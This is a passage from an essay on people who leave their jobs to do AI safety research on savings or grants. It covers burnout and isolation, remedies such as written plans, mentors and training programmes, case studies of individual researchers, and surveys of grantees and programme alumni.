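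When the deadline came, they still didn't know what to do next. They decided they just needed to think a little more, and set no new deadline. Over the next two months, they gradually stopped getting work done. They were embarrassed by how little progress they had made, so they stopped wanting to talk to people, and they began to dread sitting down at their desk.

They got out of this by applying for whatever training was available. In January 2024 they went to London for ARENA, a machine learning engineering course held in an office shared by several AI safety groups. They worked ten-hour days and enjoyed it. Within a few weeks, they had sorted out the ideas they had struggled with at home, largely by explaining them to other people. A researcher from Apollo Research in the same office spent a weekend helping them build a first version of an experiment, which was promising enough to become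 a project. They then supervised four people on it through SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme.

The researcher credited the conversations and the relief of no longer having to figure everything out at once. One case can't show which mattered more, and the months of thinking beforehand probably helped too. But their embarrassment seems important, because it kept them away from people who could have helped when they most needed it.

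Burnout can also make it harder to fall back on another job. The person who quit in 2017 to study machine learning, and later recommended a hard deadline for returning to work, had no job offer from a safety organisation after a year. By then they were too burned out to interview for other machine learning jobs and went back to web development. It is unclear who paid for that year. Someone saving for a job search might want to include enough money for a month or two of rest.

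There seems to be no survey of independent researchers' wellbeing. The closest evidence is a survey of people working on AI, animal welfare and other large problems, which Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, described to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Each question received about 60 to 110 answers. Of respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had experienced burnout and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Loneliness or isolation was less common, at 32%, according to *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*.

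*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected*, a 2024 survey of AI safety people in Australia and New Zealand, far from the main research hubs, found that two-thirds of respondents felt this way at least sometimes. Respondents rated lack of mentorship as a barrier at 3.03 out of 5, just below the lack of well-paid local jobs at 3.11. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show that distance from the hubs doubles loneliness. Neither result separates independent researchers from employees.

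A commenter under *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* compared Greenberg's figures with studies of early-career academics and found many of them similar. The commenter suspected that some of the distress came from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and less of it from the danger of AI. That seems plausible, and it is bad news for people living on savings, whose careers are very uncertain.

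### What helps

A written plan is the least expensive remedy. Hobbhahn recommends writing two or three pages before starting, covering the goal, how the project would help, the concrete steps and how it relates to other research. The researcher then asks someone more senior whether the project is worthwhile and small enough to do independently. Asking too early brings comments the researcher could have thought of alone, but waiting too long can waste months. A plan like this could prevent some of the narrowing, though it won't relieve loneliness.

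Collaborators help with both problems. The collaboration can be as light as a short monthly call. Hobbhahn warns that independent researchers have to look for collaborators themselves, because most people don't say publicly what they are working on.

Training programmes provide mentors, colleagues and deadlines, and Hobbhahn thought joining one was almost surely better than working alone for anyone whose interests matched. Getting in has become much harder since then. The commenter who summarised the MATS interviews put the programme's acceptance rate at about 15% around 2024 and 4–7% more recently. For people who don't get in, having a mentor may matter more than working near other researchers. One EA Forum writer's impression was that in-person study with a mentor works best, followed by online study with a mentor, in-person study without one, online study without one and, far behind, solo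 study.

Being near other researchers still has advantages. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, by an engineer in Christchurch, New Zealand, notes that remote work is common but that people learn a lot more in San Francisco or London. The engineer regularly travels to meet people. Moving to a hub is expensive. If it added $1,000 a month to the hypothetical researcher's costs, nine usable months would become seven and a half. Having colleagues doesn't prevent burnout either. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, by someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, reports a fair amount of burnout among the people there, who come from many of the main AI safety organisations.

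Deadlines work better when somebody else knows about them. The former MIRI contractor ignored a private deadline but finished projects under SPAR's three-month schedule. However, on that schedule they also felt pressure to use all their mentees' work and found it harder to change direction. Hobbhahn suggests committing from the start to publish a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked. Someone living on savings could also agree with a friend or mentor on a date to decide whether to continue, set while they still have money left.

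AI models can supply some of the missing feedback. In 2023 the researcher who replied to Ngo was writing meeting notes for an imaginary team of an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, and sometimes had GPT-4 play the parts. Models have become far better since then and are probably the quickest way for a lone researcher to find mistakes in code or statistics. It is less clear how well they replace a mentor's judgement about which questions matter, and nobody seems to have compared the two. A positive review from a model also doesn't show that an employer or funder will value the result.

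People may also accept a model's answer too easily when they have no other. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* cites an estimate by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that the field loses 6–7% of its output to mental health problems. It says openly that the author only skimmed the model's report but thought the estimate seemed fairly reasonable, and readers could object in the comments. A researcher working alone could choose their next three months of work in the same way, with nobody to object.

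## How self-funded researchers fared

Many people have written about leaving a job to work on AI safety, but very few clearly did so on savings. Only one of the people described below clearly reports drawing down savings each month, and that person was running a startup. Another, a web developer, probably lived on savings too. Several others don't say what they lived on, and the rest had grants, scholarships or wages.

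### Into funded work

Wentworth's career is probably closest to what people hope for when they quit their jobs. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth describes leaving a data science job in late 2018, trying a few different things, and getting a first grant in late 2019. Wentworth doesn't say who paid for the year in between, though savings are the obvious guess. Wentworth was not a beginner by then, having already written on LessWrong and worked on some problems about agency before quitting.

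By 2021 Wentworth was 29 and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report credits Wentworth with a huge amount of high-quality work that had influenced top researchers, and four of the fund's six managers gave a $35,000 grant the highest possible score. The fund's *December 2021* report lists another $50,000 for Wentworth. The $35,000 was for testing the idea about natural abstractions that Ngo later thought newcomers overrated, so the funding didn't settle whether the research was promising.

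The first engineer at Triplebyte, a recruiting startup, got into AI alignment after a period of study. MIRI had offered them a software internship, but taking it meant leaving a company that was doing well, and they expected any later engineering job to pay much less. A few months later they quit, studied machine learning and volunteered as an interviewer for MIRI, which then offered them a full-time job. They don't say who paid for their months of study. MIRI had been interested in them before they quit, so it is unclear how much the studying contributed to the job offer.

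Manifund counts its 2023 grant to Joseph Bloom among its biggest successes. According to Manifund, Bloom had worked independently for six months when the $25,000 grant arrived in July 2023 and paid for six more. Bloom already had money from FTX when leaving the biology startup in 2022, but it is unclear how long that money lasted or whether savings covered any of the time before the grant. Another $25,000 donation and several small ones brought the total Bloom raised on the site to $51,400.

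Google DeepMind had recently turned Bloom down after an interview, and the independent work began slowly. In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom wrote that two published posts hadn't been particularly popular, and didn't claim to have advanced alignment or interpretability much. With the main donors' agreement, Bloom dropped the original plan and took up sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Bloom continued this work at MATS under Nanda, got another six months of funding elsewhere, and released SAE Lens, a software library that other researchers now use widely. Bloom later collaborated with DeepMind. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page now lists Bloom as Head of Model Transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

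Bloom changed direction more than three months into the grant, and so more than nine months after starting independent work. By then, the hypothetical researcher with savings for nine months of research would have been spending the money reserved for a job search and would have had few results to show.

Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, received six months of funding to help with Bloom's original project. Bailey accepted the money before realising that interpretability research didn't suit them. Someone living on savings could have switched topics immediately, although Bloom's experience suggests that donors may agree to a change if asked. Bailey stayed and took over engineering tasks, which left Bloom more time for research. Bailey then applied for jobs testing what AI models can do, got far in Apollo Research's hiring process but received no offer, and joined the British government's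 AI task force. They spent eighteen months at the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the task force, and now work at Arcadia Impact.

Bailey had planned to leave the field if unable to find a job and rejected for funding twice. This rule makes sense for someone with other income but is risky for someone living on savings, because two slow rejections could take a year.

Adam Shai gave up academic neuroscience around the start of 2024, after working towards a professorship for more than a decade. Shai had a one-year-old daughter and worried about supporting a family. PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship in AI safety, supported the move, but Shai doesn't say how much money was involved or whether savings covered the rest. Shai had repeatedly tried and failed to apply computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, to neuroscience data, but it worked much better on AI. Within the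 year, Shai and Paul Riechers, who knew the theory deeply, had founded a research organisation, Simplex. Shai's move fits Wentworth's advice to bring in knowledge that the field lacks, but Shai still underestimated how hard it would be to raise money and how long it would take.

The former MIRI contractor who got stuck working alone in late 2023 also found a job within about a year. In *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI*, they describe joining the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where their team helps the US government prepare for AI security incidents. They were happy with the outcome but thought it involved more luck than they would like.

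Byrnes is a useful comparison because a salary, rather than savings, supported the whole attempt. Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019 and began looking for full-time funding around June 2020. Byrnes's first original ideas turned out to be bad. LTFF rejected Byrnes's application, with advice on what was missing, but the application reached other funders and one of them offered a grant a few months later. Someone living on savings at $5,000 a month would have spent $75,000 over the fifteen months before Byrnes began looking for funding, though working full-time would presumably have taken fewer months. Byrnes avoided that expense but found such intense hobbies exhausting alongside a full-time job and children.

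### Back to other work

Richard Möhn wrote the most detailed account of a failed attempt. According to *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn spent a year from April 2016 as a research student in Kagoshima, Japan, then worked part-time to pay for further attempts until the winter of 2018–19. It is unclear who paid for the student year. Christiano funded nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020. Wages and a grant therefore supported the attempt more than savings did.

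Over the four years, Möhn published a write-up on interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error, wrote several pieces of research software, drew up 23 project ideas and ran experiments on one of them. Christiano didn't continue the funding, and two grantmakers, including LTFF, rejected Möhn's applications. AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams work on research projects, accepted Möhn and chose Möhn's proposal for one of its teams. But Möhn couldn't find money to live on from March to May 2020 and gave up.

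Möhn first thought the biggest mistake had been to pursue results and jobs from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. Nine months later, Möhn thought projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area. When Linsefors asked what would have helped, Möhn named a patient mentor at the start. These explanations are all plausible, as is living far from other researchers, but one failed attempt isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

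A commenter suggested a cheaper route: working as a machine learning engineer anywhere for a year or two, then applying to a safety team. Möhn agreed, and couldn't remember why they had dismissed the idea. Möhn considered it after leaving research, but the pandemic made a steady income seem more important, so Möhn took a software engineering job. Möhn stayed involved in the field by coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp.

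The web developer who studied machine learning for a year from 2017 roughly followed a curriculum that Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, had set out on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The plan was sensible, and they checked it with several people, including a careers adviser. They later told someone in a similar position not to spend too much of their savings, which suggests that savings paid for at least some of the year. But they remember applying only to Ought, OpenAI and perhaps a couple of other safety organisations, which is very few applications for a year's work. The startup that hired them as a web developer had suggested there might eventually be some machine learning work, but the job wasn't a good fit. They are now a senior web developer and consider the attempt one of their failures, though they also took up dancing that year and call it by far the best thing they have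 ever done for their health.

A Canadian software developer who decided to change careers in early 2023 fared worse than Bloom or Bailey, though they were trying to enter AI policy instead of alignment research. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) describes how the developer was badly burnt out from coding and took a master's degree in international affairs with scholarships. They wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises, sent research summaries to a senior official and got a government summer internship. Then they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. A year after the internship they hadn't had any interviews, and they gave up. They don't say who paid for that year.

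People who should have known kept saying that the developer sounded extremely well qualified. The developer couldn't reconcile this with the results, and suspected that employers preferred someone who had already worked in AI governance. People can offer encouragement without committing to anything, so a person living on savings should probably give more weight to interviews and offers.

Running out of money may also be only one of several reasons for stopping. In *RAISE post-mortem*, the founder of an AI safety education project describes quitting when they were out of money, tired, and less convinced that the project was important. It is unclear where the money had come from. Someone had tentatively offered the founder a grant to step back and work out what AI safety needed, but the founder turned it down for career reasons. More savings might only have delayed the decision to quit.

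### A startup on savings

The Coordinal founder gives the clearest account of spending savings, though the money went toward a startup as well as research. They left a machine learning job in autumn 2024, after taking part in MATS, to build a platform that would automate AI safety experiments. They spent much of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demonstrations, and paid for computing power as well as their own living costs. None of the applications succeeded. In April the company raised $125,000 after an investor who had turned the founder down reconsidered. The founder found that more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors, and that the rest pays two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months.

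By January 2026 the founder had parted with two co-founders. Working alone, they made a last attempt to improve the system's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and spent about $30,000 on computing in a month. It is unclear how much of this came from savings and how much from the investment. The average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62, on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution. But newer models soon did as well or better, and a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a one-year budget of $1 million, citing a lack of research experience. The founder then turned to contract work after a work trial with the evaluation group METR didn't lead to a job.

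The founder distrusted grants too small for the work, and also concluded that a project like theirs needs six to twelve months at a stretch without fundraising. This makes sense for a company that needs engineers and servers before it has anything to show, but it applies less to someone working alone. Bloom's $51,400 would cover about ten months at $5,000 a month, which is enough to finish something or change direction once. The founder also wondered whether independent funding and a loose affiliation would have been better than starting an organisation. They regretted being too frugal early on, and thought they should have run the benchmark experiments six to ten months sooner. People living on savings may make the same mistake, because spending too little on an experiment can delay the result and cost them several more months' rent.

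### Grant winners and programme alumni

Nobody seems to have followed a group of self-funded researchers over time. The nearest substitutes are studies of people who won grants or got into training programmes.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, briefly searched online for the recipients of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them, and compared the results with what one might have expected. Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and six had too little information to judge. Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40%, although the eleven made up 48% of the grants and about 40% of the money. If all six unknown cases had succeeded, the rate by number would have been 74%. Sempere left out five other grants because of conflicts of interest. The 23 grants are a poor measure of independent research because they also funded educational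 videos and a community centre in Moscow.

Sempere also observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. To Sempere, this suggested that people should first do something for free, show that they can do it and get paid later, though this has tradeoffs. This approach makes the applicant, rather than the funder, pay for finding out who is good, which the commenter under Arnold's post had complained was unfair.

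Grants can also pay for more time than most savings would. LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features inside language models, work quite similar to what Anthropic later published. Two years at $5,000 a month would take $120,000 of savings, before computing costs.

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78% of respondents. Among everyone surveyed, the share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

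The survey didn't separate the 29% who were independent into those on grants and those living on savings. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another said short-term grants were now too stressful. MATS paid participants $4,800 a month in summer 2023, yet 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. That may mean they could have lived on other money for a few months, or just that they badly wanted to get in.

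An analysis of a later MATS survey, which received 123 replies in 2025, gives even higher but inconsistent figures. Its table puts the share working at AI safety organisations between 83% and 100% in every group, while its text gives 50 to 80% or more. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound.

A separate review used 647 profiles from nine fellowships instead of survey responses. It found that 11% had done another fellowship afterwards, so even getting into a selective programme doesn't always lead straight to a job.

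Unlike all these groups, people living on savings don't need anyone to select them. Gleave was wary of long-term independent research but supported LTFF's 2021 grant to Adam Shimi, who had a PhD, about an hour a week of informal mentoring from a MIRI researcher, and plans to join an organisation. Someone living on savings may have none of these, and may be self-funded because a grantmaker or programme rejected them. Not all self-funded people are weaker candidates, since some are experienced engineers who never applied. But I expect them to do worse on average than grant winners and MATS alumni, who had money and often mentors and colleagues.

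### Who goes missing

The people who can be traced are also an unusual group. Manifund told Bloom's story in a fundraising post for its grants programme, after choosing which past grants to present as successes. Bailey wrote about mistakes partly because impressive research gets more attention, which makes readers overestimate what the average researcher produces. People who fail have less reason to write about it, and others may protect their privacy. Sempere, for example, assessed most grantees individually but kept the assessments private because a bad public review might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

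However, a lack of public output doesn't always mean that a researcher failed. Sempere followed up on some grantees with little online presence and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The same must be true of some self-funded researchers, who don't even have a grant report to record their work.

How people seem to have fared also depends on when someone checks. In *Deco's quick takes*, Deco, a software engineer, wrote about spending a summer on AI safety courses when only two months had passed. One commenter on Möhn's essay had mostly given up on alignment around 2005, dropped out of a PhD and become a software engineer, then began contributing again as a hobby in 2017. A 2010 survey would have counted them as having left for good. A fair picture would require listing people when they quit their jobs and checking on all of them several years later.

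Even that wouldn't show what the same people would have done if they had stayed employed. Nanda apparently believed Bloom might have learned faster at DeepMind, though another respected researcher thought Bloom might be learning more alone. One MATS participant thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their previous machine learning job. Möhn could have spent four years being paid to learn the skills the attempt turned out to require, but might have lost interest in alignment.
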